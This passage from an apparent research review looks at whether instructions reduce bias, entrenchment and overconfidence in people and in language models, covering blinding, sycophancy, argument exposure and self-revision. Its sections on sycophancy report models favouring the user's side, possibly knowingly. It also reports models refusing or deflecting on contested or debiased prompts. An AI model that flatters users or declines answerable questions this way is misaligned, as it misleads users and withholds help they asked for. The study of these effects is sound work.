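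The two studies are compatible, because He and colleagues' models received no new information while they reasoned, whereas Akke and colleagues' models received results after every batch. The right advice may therefore depend on whether new evidence is arriving. A reminder to doubt earlier opinions makes sense for a model that becomes more confident in a view just by reasoning about it, but it could make the problem worse for a model that already abandons its earlier opinions too quickly.

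Akke and colleagues also tried a one-sentence instruction to consider every option and choose experiments that would reduce uncertainty. It didn't significantly change how unusual or varied the chosen experiments were. The models already mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning without it, so the instruction mostly repeated a goal they already had. But they kept choosing experiments close to those listed in the prompt. A statistical tool that estimated each option's uncertainty helped, and removing the list of past results while keeping the tool helped more.

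### Entrenchment on questions without a known answer

He and colleagues tested whether entrenchment goes with poor judgment by comparing Martingale Scores with Brier scores. In forecasting, the combinations of model and prompt whose Martingale Scores were further from zero also tended to be less accurate. They couldn't show the same for papers, perhaps because acceptance decisions are unreliable. They cite an experiment at another conference in which two committees independently judged the same papers and their decisions correlated at only 0.58. The evidence for a link with accuracy therefore comes from forecasting, the domain with the least entrenchment, and nobody can check the link on r/ChangeMyView because there are no outcomes there.

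Moving further in the direction of a first belief sometimes makes it more accurate. Suppose a judge gives a first belief of 60% to claims that turn out to be true 80% of the time, and 40% to claims that are true 20% of the time. Reasoning that moves these beliefs to 80% and 20% corrects first guesses that were too cautious, but it also produces a positive Martingale Score. He et al. found that, where the answer was known, reasoning moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average, even though the scores were mostly positive. On questions of opinion, a positive score could equally come from unwarranted confidence or from overly cautious first guesses.

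Even an agent who follows Bayes' rule perfectly can have a non-zero score if she is wrong about what evidence to expect. For example, someone might be 65% sure that a film is good and think a critic is equally likely to praise or pan it. If she will move to 80% after a favourable review and 50% after an unfavourable one, she expects to average 65%. But if the critic in fact praises such films 60% of the time, her belief will drift upwards, to an average of 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 68%. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) shows that a Bayesian who only partly trusts her evidence can also drift towards what she already believes.

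He et al. cite Molavi's *The Empirical Content of Bayesianism* (2021) for the claim that the martingale property defines Bayesian rationality. Molavi's main result is much less favourable to tests based on this property. The property follows from Bayes' rule only if people have correct beliefs about how often each piece of evidence will appear. Without that assumption, almost any pattern of changing beliefs is consistent with Bayes' rule, provided there are finitely many possibilities and the person rules none of them out.

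The distinction may matter less in practice for a language model that reasons without new information. If the model produces mostly arguments for its first view and treats them as a fair sample, it becomes too confident, whether one blames its updating or its expectations. But a model that generates one-sided arguments needs an instruction to produce some for the other side, while one that already has both sets and weighs them unfairly needs to be told how to compare them.

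A probability is also hard to interpret for some opinions. The judge had to estimate how likely "yes" was to be the correct answer, which makes sense for a claim about next month's election. For a post that says inheritance is unfair, 70% could mean fairly strong agreement, or doubt about whether there is a correct answer. A model might also become more confident because it has worked out which of its values apply, and this would count as entrenchment in the score.

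Researchers could separate these problems by pairing questions on the same topic, such as whether rent control reduces housing supply and whether it is fair to landlords. Economists' estimates would provide a rough check on answers to the factual question. If the same prompt reduced entrenchment only on that question, this would be stronger evidence that value content explains the difference than a comparison of election forecasts with posts on r/ChangeMyView.

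## Fairness, moral and political questions

The models that He and colleagues tested were more entrenched on r/ChangeMyView than in forecasting, with or without the critical-thinking prompt. Perhaps a question resists debiasing simply because it involves values. To test this, we have to separate value-laden tasks by what counts as a good answer.

In equal-treatment tasks, most people agree on the right answer. If a bank would lend to a white applicant, it should lend to a Black applicant with the same income and credit record. In consistency tasks, people can disagree about the answer, such as whether it is right to kill one person to save five, but nobody's answer should depend on which of two equivalent descriptions they read. Open disputes, such as whether to permit fracking, have no agreed answer, and someone who changes sides after reading an argument may be showing good judgment or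 gullibility.

Some instructions have reduced stereotyping a good deal, which we would not expect if value content blocked debiasing. Where instructions fail on these tasks, the failures look much like those with anchoring, a bias in which values play little part.

### Telling a model to ignore race and gender

Early work on language models mostly used general instructions to avoid bias. In 2023, Ganguli and colleagues told models to avoid stereotypes, and Tamkin and colleagues tried similar instructions on 70 kinds of decision, such as whether to award someone a scholarship or prioritize them for a kidney transplant. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) conclude from this work that such instructions help some models somewhat, but often make them less sensitive to facts that should affect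 the decision.

Christian and Mazor also found problems with Tamkin and colleagues' scenarios, which a language model had written. A scenario about military recruitment used the phrase "while young, has great potential" for a Black woman but left out "while young" for a white woman. The wording, rather than race, might have led a model to favor the white recruit. Christian and Mazor rewrote 65 of the scenarios so that only race, gender and the related grammar could differ, which produced 520 prompts across two genders and four races. Another 65 prompts used "they" and mentioned neither race nor gender.

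GPT-4.1 and a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, had to answer each prompt in one word, and "yes" always favoured the person. Christian and Mazor measured how strongly a model leaned towards "yes" by taking the natural logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no", which is expressed in logits. An increase of 1.34 logits raises a 50% chance of "yes" to 79%.

They tried three short instructions and a longer exchange. In the exchange, the model saw the full scenario, then a version without race and gender, and had to consider only the second. The table shows the average distance, in logits, between each answer and the same model's answer when the scenario never mentioned race or gender.

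| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only the redacted version | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones, but differences between groups, the usual measure of discrimination, mostly shrank. Both models still favoured Black people under all three short instructions, but neither showed a significant difference between groups when given the redacted version.

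These results are compatible because a model can treat groups alike while becoming more lenient with everyone. A bank that approves every loan doesn't discriminate, but it lends to many people who won't repay. When told to ignore race and gender, both models were more likely to answer "yes" than they were on the blinded scenarios.

Part of the shift may have nothing to do with race or gender, since adding almost any sentence to a prompt can change the answer. Adding the same instructions to the blinded scenarios would show how large this effect is. The effect on GPT-4.1's answers may also be smaller than the logit figures suggest, since a fall from 10 logits to 6 lowers the probability of "yes" only from 99.995% to 99.75%.

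Some scenarios showed the kind of overcorrection that Strack and colleagues found when students rated Thomas. In a scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 at first favoured men by an average of 0.67 logits. When asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's race and gender, it favoured women by 1.95.

### Withholding the information

Christian and Mazor then gave each model a tool for prompting a fresh copy of itself that can't see the rest of the conversation. When the copy had read only the redacted scenario, the model nearly always adopted its answer. The final answers were closer to the blinded ones than answers given without any instruction, and no significant bias for or against any group remained.

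Some of this success is guaranteed by definition, because the model received the blinded answer as advice and its decision was then judged against that same answer. A blinded model can still make a bad decision about a kidney transplant, and removing information can even make a decision worse. A doctor may need to know a patient's sex to interpret a blood test, and Christian and Mazor acknowledge that fairness sometimes depends on awareness of such information.

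Models seldom used the tool without a specific reason. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used it 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 24%. When told not to discriminate, they almost never used it. Unlike "do not discriminate", which describes only the desired result, "ignore" at least suggests an operation that the tool can carry out. When the models did use the tool, they often failed to hide everything. With the "ignore" instruction, GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in a third of its requests to the copy and Qwen in 78%.

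### Procedures borrowed from psychology

In *Debias It Yourself*, Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) gave models much more detailed steps. They adapted a programme that had produced a lasting reduction in people's implicit race bias when Devine and colleagues tested it in 2012. The programme teaches people to replace a stereotype with a fairer interpretation, imagine someone who contradicts it, look for facts about the individual, take that person's perspective, or recall a good experience with a member of the group. Raj and colleagues turned each strategy into a three-step procedure.

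To make training data, Llama-3.3-70B wrote biased opinions, actions and events and answered each one using a procedure, which produced up to 67,500 pairs. In one pair, a company refuses to promote non-binary employees because it doubts they can lead. The answer identifies the stereotype, imagines a respected non-binary leader named Zephyr, and describes Zephyr's achievements. Each fine-tuning run used only 480 examples, some of them ordinary instructions unrelated to bias.

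The procedures don't carry over perfectly from people to models. Someone who remembers a good non-binary manager has a little evidence against the stereotype, but a model that learns to write "I recall a time I worked with a non-binary colleague" is making the evidence up.

Raj and colleagues tested three models on five sets of questions about stereotypes. In one question, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the model has to say which of them is the secretary. The right answer is that there isn't enough information. Besides fine-tuning, they tried guided revision, in which the model answers, rereads its answer along with the steps of a procedure, and then revises it. The bias scores in the table are averages over the five sets, measured in percentage points from the unbiased value. A negative reduction means bias increased.

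| Model | Bias at the start | Reduction from fine-tuning | Reduction from guided revision | Reduction from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.1 | 0.2 | 7.4 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 7.8 | 0.6 | 6.8 | 5.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 10.3 | −0.7 | 6.5 | 5.2 |

Guided revision removed about half of the bias in the smallest model and most of it in Qwen3.5-27B. Fine-tuning alone did almost nothing, and combining it with revision helped only the smallest model. Such large gains on a value-laden subject are hard to reconcile with the idea that value-laden content blocks debiasing.

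It is less clear that the psychological procedures caused the reduction in bias. All five worked about equally well, and the revision prompt also included a general instruction to remove bias from the answer. Raj and colleagues compared their procedures with eleven earlier methods, including Self-Debias, which more simply asks a model to explain possible bias or to answer again. On each of the three models, Self-Debias reduced bias about three-fifths as much as guided revision did on average. Much of the benefit may therefore come from a second attempt with a warning about bias.

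Some versions overcorrected. In one of the five sets, a model chooses between a more and a less stereotyped sentence, and an unbiased model should choose each half the time. Llama-3.1-8B originally chose the more stereotyped sentence 65% of the time. With a procedure and a worked example in the prompt, it did so 21% of the time, which is further from 50%.

Other versions reduced bias by avoiding the question. Raj and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B complete 50 open-ended prompts, and another model rated the results. Fine-tuning combined with guided revision cut the harm score from 0.96 to 0.10 out of 6, but the score for refusing or deflecting rose from 0.10 to 1.94 out of 2. Fine-tuning alone cut the harm score only to 0.76 but didn't increase refusals.

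Raj and colleagues tested transfer by training models on examples about one kind of bias, such as gender, and measuring other kinds. They report that these other kinds fell by up to 14.8%, though the paper also gives this figure as percentage points. With guided revision, however, the prompt always contains the steps, which apply to any stereotype. A model could improve on religion or age by following them, even if it had learned nothing from the examples about gender.

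### Philosophers and the order of cases

In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested consistency in 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. In each moral dilemma, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In Switch, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, someone can stop it by pushing a hiker into its path. In Drop, someone can stop it by pulling a lever that drops a person into its path. Participants read Switch and one of the other two in random order, and rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

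Half of the participants received an instruction to reflect by considering "potential arguments for and against the position to which you are initially attracted" and how they might respond to other descriptions of the case. They then had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. The instruction is more specific than an appeal to be fair, and it includes a form of considering the opposite.

People gave Switch an average rating of 3.2 when they read it first and 4.2 when they read it second. Apparently, many who read it second had already condemned pushing or dropping someone, and then judged the switch more harshly to match. Trying to be consistent with their earlier answer made their rating of Switch depend on the order of the questions. The table shows how many people gave both actions the same rating.

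| Pair | Switch first | Switch second |
|---|---|---|
| Push and Switch | 24% | 45% |
| Drop and Switch | 46% | 70% |

People instructed to reflect took about twice as long, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case compared with 49 for the others. The instruction also changed their moral judgments, and the share who rated both actions equally fell from 54% to 39%. But it did not significantly reduce the effect of an irrelevant detail, the order of the cases.

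Philosophers were not significantly more consistent than other academics. Among ethics professors, the share who rated both actions equally rose from 26% when Switch came first to 56% when it came second. Among other philosophers it rose from 42% to 52%, though the difference between these increases was not quite statistically significant. According to Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, later studies have confirmed that order affects philosophers too.

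Participants also chose between two responses to a disaster. In one version, a disease will kill 800 people. One programme will certainly save 200 of them, while a riskier one has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. In a different wording, 600 people will die under the safe programme. Among philosophers, 79% chose the risky programme when the options described deaths and 32% when they described people saved. The figures for other academics were 83% and 43%. Reflection did not significantly reduce the effect of wording either.

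The two descriptions may not be quite equivalent. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which makes the safe programme look better, and "600 people will die" as "at least 600", which makes it look worse. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that such readings should affect both scenarios each person read, but answers to the second were closer to an even split. Their reply isn't decisive, because someone who has just chosen the safe programme might choose it again to be consistent, even if the new wording makes it less attractive.

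The failure of reflection can be explained without appealing to people's values. As with anchoring, people who want to correct the bias have to know what they would have said without it, and the instruction to reflect didn't include that information.

### Taking the user's side

A model can check how it would have answered a different prompt. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, such as one between roommates about when to wash the dishes, and gave each party's account in full. The prompts differed only in which account came first and which one was the user's. The verdict shouldn't depend on which party is the user, though people may disagree about who is right.

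On average, labelling a position as the user's own raised GPT-4.1's support for it by 9.3 logits and Qwen's by 16.1. This tendency to side with the user is a form of sycophancy. Qwen still favoured the user's position by more than 11 logits when told not to be sycophantic, to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if it didn't know. The last two instructions reduced GPT-4.1's bias to between 2.5 and 6.6 logits. Telling it not to be sycophantic made it oppose the user's position by 5.9 logits.

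Withholding the information helped here too, though less completely than with race and gender. When GPT-4.1 received the verdict of a copy whose prompt identified the parties only by letters, such as "Person D" and "Person Q", it followed that verdict in 79% of cases, and more often when the verdict favoured the user (83%) than when it didn't (76%). Christian and Mazor see this as evidence that models are sometimes knowingly sycophantic. But we needn't assume intent, because the same pattern would appear if the user's label and the blinded verdict each influenced the answer.

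Christian and Mazor tested two old models, which had to give one-word answers without reasoning first. A newer model in thinking mode might correct itself better or use the tool more often. It would still have to estimate what it would have said without the information, and asking a fresh copy would probably remain more direct.

### Reading the other side's reasons

Open disputes have no standard answer and no obvious fact to hide. In *Resistance to Position Change, Motivated Reasoning, and Polarization*, Stanley, Henne and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when people simply read more reasons. The 3,001 participants chose a side on fracking, animal testing, drone strikes, the gold standard or standardised tests, then read eight reasons for their position, eight against it, or all sixteen. They rated each reason out of 9 and could then change sides.

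Of the 1,000 people who read both sets of reasons, 85 changed their position. People who read only opposing reasons were about twice as likely to change. Among those who kept their position, people who read only supporting reasons rated them about 1.8 points higher than other people rated opposing reasons. The gap was still 1.5 points among people who said that no reason had influenced their first choice, so having already thought about the subject doesn't fully explain the gap.

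People changed their minds most about the gold standard. On that question, 42% of those who read both sides and kept their position said no reason had guided their first choice, compared with 18% to 27% on the other four questions. This suggests that reading reasons has more effect when people had fewer reasons for their original opinion, even among political questions of the same kind.

People who read both sides and kept their position became slightly more confident, by 0.36 points out of 9. This average leaves out everyone who changed sides, and so probably the people whose confidence fell most. Reading only supporting reasons raised confidence by 0.73, while reading only opposing ones lowered it by 0.11. Combining those two effects would produce about the same rise as reading both sides did, so the rise needn't mean that the opposing reasons backfired.

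Reading opposing reasons can also change what people think of their opponents. In *Exposure to Opposing Reasons Reduces Negative Impressions of Ideological Opponents*, Stanley, Whitehead and colleagues found that people expect their opponents to have worse reasons than their allies have. The more strongly people believed this, the more likely they were to say that their opponents lacked intelligence and moral character. Reading arguments for the opposing position gave them a more favourable impression of their opponents. A researcher who recorded only changes of position would miss this effect.

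Neither of these experiments told people to be open-minded. Asking people to argue for the other side is a more active instruction, and it usually makes them more receptive to that side. Lewis (2019), in *Questionable decisions*, reproduces an abstract by Catapano, Tormala and Rucker that describes three experiments with 2,734 people. Asking participants to take an opponent's perspective while arguing for the other side made them less receptive, and their attitudes changed less.

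Values may matter here, though they didn't for the order of moral dilemmas. Suppose someone who supports strict gun control tries to argue like a committed hunter. She may produce arguments about tradition and self-reliance, which matter little to her. If she looked for her own reasons against strict gun control, she might think of the cost of enforcement, which she does care about. If this explanation is right, asking people for the strongest opposing argument by their own standards should work better than asking them to think like an opponent.

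### Being moved by arguments and weighing them well

In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) measured how readily nine language models changed their positions on disputed issues. They took 107 questions and about a thousand arguments from Britannica's ProCon website, and asked each model to choose a side with no arguments, with arguments for one side only, with a three-to-one mixture, or with equal numbers for each side. They tested four of the models on only the ten issues that most divided the other five. The questions were neutrally worded, and they varied the arguments, not the instruction.

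The models' verdicts often changed greatly depending on which arguments they read. Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to remove historic statues, but it supported removal every time after reading only arguments in favour and opposed it 97% of the time after reading only arguments against. Llama 3.1 405B always gave a negative verdict on the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, when all four arguments it read were against the law. When one of the four favoured the law, it gave a negative verdict only 7% of the time.

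We can't tell from this whether Llama weighed the arguments well. The one favourable argument may have been excellent. Llama may also have favoured the law before it read any arguments. A single argument could then have been enough to restore that view, which would look more like entrenchment than open-mindedness.

Triedman and Shmatikov combined such changes into an open-mindedness score. It counts only changes that reverse a model's original position, and multiplies each by its size. A reversal after equal numbers of arguments for each side counts three times as much as one after arguments for only one side. A model can therefore get a high score by reversing its position when the arguments are evenly balanced. Triedman and Shmatikov describe the score as a measure of susceptibility to manipulation, and don't claim that a higher score is better.

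Arguments in a prompt can also change a model's answer without persuading it. Claude Opus 4 refused to take a position on gun control 83% of the time when the prompt contained no arguments. Across the contentious issues it tended to avoid, these refusals disappeared when the prompt included arguments, even balanced ones. Perhaps the model then treated the question as a request to assess the arguments rather than to give its own political opinion.

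These models changed sides much more readily than the people who read sixteen reasons, but nobody has established how much either group should have changed. Researchers could learn more by varying the quality of the arguments. Someone who weighs arguments well should change their view more after a strong argument than after a weak one, and shouldn't change it again after reading the same argument in different words. An instruction to be open-minded would help if it increased the response to strong arguments without increasing the response to repetition.

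Political even-handedness is easier to test, because testing it is a consistency task that doesn't require deciding which side is right. A developer can ask a model for an essay in favour of gun control and another against it, then compare their quality and how often the model refuses each request. But a model could write two equally good essays and still misjudge the evidence. If the evidence on whether gun laws prevent deaths strongly favours one side, two equally persuasive essays would mislead readers about it.

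## Reconsidering an answer that may be wrong

The models that Triedman and Shmatikov tested changed sides after reading arguments. Researchers have also asked people and models to assume their first answer was wrong and answer again, with nothing new to read. The researchers usually average a person's two answers but replace a model's first answer with its second. Replacement is a harder test because the second answer has to be better than the first.

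### Why a worse second guess can help

*The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2009) describes a method called dialectical bootstrapping. Someone makes an estimate, assumes it is wrong, and thinks of reasons why. They use those reasons to judge whether the first estimate was too high or too low, then make a second one. The final answer is the average of the two.

Suppose a bridge opened in 1850, and someone first guesses 1870, 20 years too late. The table shows how different second guesses would affect the average of the two guesses.

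| Second guess | Its error | Average with 1870 | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1860 | 10 years late | 1865 | 15 years late |
| 1810 | 40 years early | 1840 | 10 years early |
| 1880 | 30 years late | 1875 | 25 years late |
| 1780 | 70 years early | 1825 | 25 years early |

The guess of 1810 is twice as far out as the first guess, but it halves the error of the average because the two errors are in opposite directions. If the first guess is too high by e, and the second guess minus the true value is s, the average beats the first guess whenever:

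−3e < s < e

Suppose an event happened in 1850 and someone first guesses 1870. Averaging that with a second guess brings the answer closer to the true date if the second guess is between 1790 and 1870. Herzog and Hertwig call this the gain range, and it shrinks as the first guess improves. If the first guess is 1852, only a second guess between 1844 and 1852 helps.

### How much people gain

Herzog and Hertwig asked students to date 40 historical events, such as the discovery of electricity. They then told 50 of the students to assume their first estimates were wrong and estimate again. The second estimates were not reliably better than the first, but averaging the two reduced the typical error by 4.1%. Another 51 students guessed again without that instruction, and averaging reduced their error by only 0.3%. Averaging one student's estimate with another's reduced the error most, by 7.1%.

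The students who assumed their first guess was wrong made a second guess on the opposite side of the true date 13.6% of the time, compared with 7.9% for those who just guessed again and 17.6% for guesses from two different people. The instruction seems to have made one person's errors a little more like those of two people. But about a quarter of the students who followed it became less accurate.

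White and Antonakis reanalysed the data and disagreed about what the instruction had added. Herzog and Hertwig (2013) summarise the dispute in *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*. Students who just guessed again repeated their first answer exactly in 20% of cases, compared with 1% for those who assumed they were wrong. When White and Antonakis used a measure that didn't depend on how many answers were identical, the instruction's advantage disappeared.

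The measure matters partly because Herzog and Hertwig used each student's median gain. If a student's error falls by 10% and 6% on two questions, stays the same on a third, and rises by 2% and 4% on two more, the median gain is zero, though the mean is 2%. The median can therefore hide an improvement among people who just guess again, if they repeat some of their answers.

Herzog and Hertwig replied that people really are reluctant to change an answer, and that the instruction is meant to overcome this reluctance. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show whether the reasons people thought of helped. Perhaps the instruction mainly stopped people from repeating their first answer, in which case asking for a different number might work just as well.

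In five of the nine studies in *The Psychology of Second Guesses* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2021), people made an estimate, such as the percentage of survey respondents who preferred politics to sports, and then had to give a second, different one. The average of the two estimates was more accurate than the first in 47% to 55% of cases, depending on the study, so any benefit was small.

Some participants first had to say whether their original guess was too high or too low, which is one of the steps in dialectical bootstrapping. This reduced the average's success rate to between 46% and 50%. The rate fell in all five studies, but the drop was statistically significant in only three.

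The question led more people to make a second guess even further from the middle of the scale than their first. Someone who has guessed 70% and doesn't know which way to move may decide that the answer is higher still. But about three-quarters of the first guesses were already too far from the middle. When the correct answer was extreme, the question made averaging the two guesses more useful. Gaertig and Simmons didn't ask for reasons first, so they tested only part of Herzog and Hertwig's instruction. Their results suggest that asking people to choose a direction can do harm if they have no information about which direction is right.

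### Answering as an opponent would

Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2022), in *Taking a Disagreeing Perspective Improves the Accuracy of People's Quantitative Estimates*, asked people to estimate a quantity and then answer again as someone they often disagree with would. In five preregistered experiments with 6,425 people, averaging the two answers improved accuracy.

*Drawing Generalizable Conclusions From Multilevel Models* reanalysed the data and found that the benefit was illusory, because the original analysis had not allowed for the instruction's effect varying from question to question. *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions* examined that variation in three more preregistered experiments, with 2,884 people, and found that an opponent's perspective helped on difficult questions and did harm on easier ones.

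The gain range may explain this. People tend to make small errors on easy questions, so a very different second guess will often fall outside the range. The same problem arises when the answer is near the end of a scale. Behavioral Scientist's *Tap into the Wisdom of Your 'Inner Crowd'* gives the example of asking what percentage of American adults own a mobile phone. The answer was 95%, and taking an opponent's perspective made the average of people's two guesses less accurate. Someone who first says 90% can benefit only from a second guess above 90%, and they are unlikely to guess that high when imagining an opponent's view.

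### When the second answer replaces the first

Self-correction is when a language model reviews and revises its own answer. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, look for problems in the answer, and then answer again. In one version, the researchers stopped the process as soon as the answer was correct, so a model revised only its mistakes. In the other, the model had to decide whether to keep its answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after up to two rounds of revision.

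| Model and task | First answer | Revised, with feedback | Revised, without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

Revision improved accuracy when models received feedback but reduced it when they didn't. Most of the improvement may have come from the feedback itself. The common-sense questions have five options each, so guessing at random among the remaining options would correct half of a model's mistakes in two tries. Guessing alone would have raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it achieved.

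Without feedback, the models couldn't reliably identify which of their answers were wrong. GPT-3.5 did especially badly on common-sense questions, perhaps because the wrong options often sound relevant, and a request to look for problems makes switching to one of them seem like an improvement.

Some earlier gains from revision can be explained by differences between the prompts. In a task where a model had to write text that included a list of concepts, revision raised the score from 53% to 61%, but the revision prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt had. When Huang, Chen and colleagues put the full description in the first prompt, the model scored 82% on its first attempt, and revision lowered the score to 75%.

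In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the field and reached a similar conclusion. They found no successful self-correction in general tasks when the feedback came only from a prompted model. Reliable outside feedback and large-scale fine-tuning helped, and a few tasks were unusually well suited to revision. The work by Jhaveri and colleagues fits this pattern, because the fine-tuned models they let retry mathematics problems were always told when an answer was wrong.

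### Does revision work better now?

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 models whose weights are public and separated the mistakes that revision corrected from the correct answers it spoiled:

Change in accuracy = (1 − A) × R − A × H

Whether revision raises accuracy depends on how many of the first answers were right, what share of the wrong answers it corrects, and what share of the right answers it makes wrong. On school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and changed 19% of its right ones to wrong ones. Since only 17% of its first answers were right, its accuracy rose by more than 25 points. With the same two rates, a model that started at 90% accuracy would lose about 14 points, and one that started at 65% would break even. A model that starts with high accuracy therefore has to change a much smaller share of its right answers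 to gain from revision.

Llama's first score is also surprisingly low for these problems. The first prompt may have given it too little room to reason. If so, revision partly let it do reasoning it should have done at the start. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a model trained to reason at length, answered 92% of the same problems correctly at first. It then corrected 27 wrong answers and changed 31 correct ones to wrong, although Zhang's limit on reasoning length cut off many of its attempts.

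Across all the models, revision lowered accuracy in 10 of 28 cases on school mathematics, 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning, and 20 of 28 on yes-or-no questions about a short text. Zhang gave eleven models five different revision prompts on the reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral prompt lowered it least. Pushing models harder to change their answers made more right answers wrong than it corrected, so "assume your answer is wrong" may be a particularly bad instruction when most answers are right.

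Revising only some answers may avoid part of the damage. Zhang trained a filter that used signals from the first answer, such as the model's confidence, to decide whether to ask for a revision. On the reading questions, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 81% to 72% when it revised every answer but rose to 86% with the filter. On causal reasoning, however, the filter for another model blocked revisions that would have raised that model's accuracy by 28 points. Zhang treats these results as exploratory.

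Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, found more encouraging results with five newer models. In one task, models had to set several variables to "true" or "false" so that a set of logical conditions all held. Solutions are hard to find but easy to check. The table compares this task with the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The last column, calculated from the published results, shows how many of its correct exam answers each model abandoned.

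| Model | Logic, first → revised | Exam, first → revised | Correct exam answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35% → 65% | 10% → 13% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% → 94% | 11% → 14% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79% → 93% | 14% → 20% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 61% → 83% | 17% → 24% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro (3 for logic, 2.5 for the exam) | 97% → 100% | 34% → 35% | 27% |

On the logic task, the models almost never abandoned a correct answer, and their accuracy rose a good deal. Nobody told them whether they were right, but they could check their answer against each condition themselves. Revision may therefore need a reliable check, which can come from the task itself or from an outside source.

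The exam gains are less impressive. Claude Haiku 4.5 seems to have been guessing again more than finding mistakes. It abandoned about three-quarters of its correct answers and still improved slightly, because almost nine in ten of its first answers were wrong.

The 2023 finding that revision without feedback makes reasoning worse can no longer be assumed to hold generally. Stav and colleagues found that revision helped on every benchmark when they combined results from the five models. But they didn't test whether the same amount of extra computation in another form, such as a longer first attempt, would have helped as much. The strongest model gained at most three points on each test scored by accuracy, perhaps because it already checks its work while reasoning.

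Revision can also make an answer worse when there is no clear mistake. In Codenames, a word game, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns when asked to reconsider, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved, so the drop may be specific to this model and task.

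### Holding on and giving way

A model reconsidering its answer can err by keeping a wrong answer or by giving up a right one. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, found both tendencies in Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. Researchers can measure a model's confidence without leaving it any memory of its first answer, which they can't do with people. Kumaran and colleagues used this method and found that having chosen an answer made the models more confident in it and less likely to change it.

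The models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, compared with advice that agreed. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer to a yes-or-no question, and an adviser is right 70% of the time. By Bayes' rule, agreement should raise the model's confidence to 90%, and disagreement should lower it to 63%, so the model should keep its answer either way. If it treats a disagreeing adviser as though they were right 90% of the time, its confidence falls to 31% and it gives up an answer that is probably correct.

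A general instruction to doubt the first answer might make a model less likely to keep a wrong answer but more likely to drop a right one when criticized, since "you may be wrong" is itself a mild criticism. Asking the question again in a new conversation might work better against the first problem, because the model would have no earlier answer to keep.

The puzzles about invented creatures in Sadhu and colleagues' DERELAB test show similar differences between models. In puzzles about general rules, GPT-5.1 almost never gave up an answer that a new fact had overturned. In puzzles about family trees of categories, it changed its answer after fewer than 1% of irrelevant facts, while Llama-3.1-8B did so after 36%. Telling both models to change their answers more readily would therefore make little sense.

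Thinking mode, which nearly removed Qwen3-32B's bias towards supporting facts, also made the model more likely to change its answer when the correct answer changed during a conversation. It kept its first answer in 48% of these cases without thinking mode and 3% with it.

A smaller change to the procedure had the opposite effect. Sadhu and colleagues normally asked for the model's answer first and then asked whether the new fact strengthened or weakened the conclusion. For Qwen3-32B without thinking mode, reversing the order widened the gap in accuracy between supporting and contradicting facts from 67 points to 82. The share of weakening facts the model recognised also fell from 80% to 41%. Deciding on an answer apparently involved reasoning that also helped the model assess the fact.

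### Five estimates in one reply

Models can also combine several answers instead of replacing the first. Huang, Chen and colleagues had a version of GPT-3.5 solve each school mathematics problem nine separate times. Taking the most common answer raised accuracy from 77% to 88%. When copies of the model debated their answers, so that the attempts influenced each other, accuracy reached only 83% with the same number of responses.

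Asking for several estimates in a single reply would take less computation, but those estimates would not be independent. A model writes one token at a time, and everything it has written so far affects what comes next. If its first estimate is too high, the others will probably be too high too.

The size of the error that remains after averaging depends on how similar the individual errors are. If each of n estimates has a typical error of σ, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the average has a typical error of:

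σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

If five estimates are each typically off by 10 points and their errors are independent, their average is typically off by 4.5 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is typically off by 9.2 points, so the four extra estimates improve accuracy very little.

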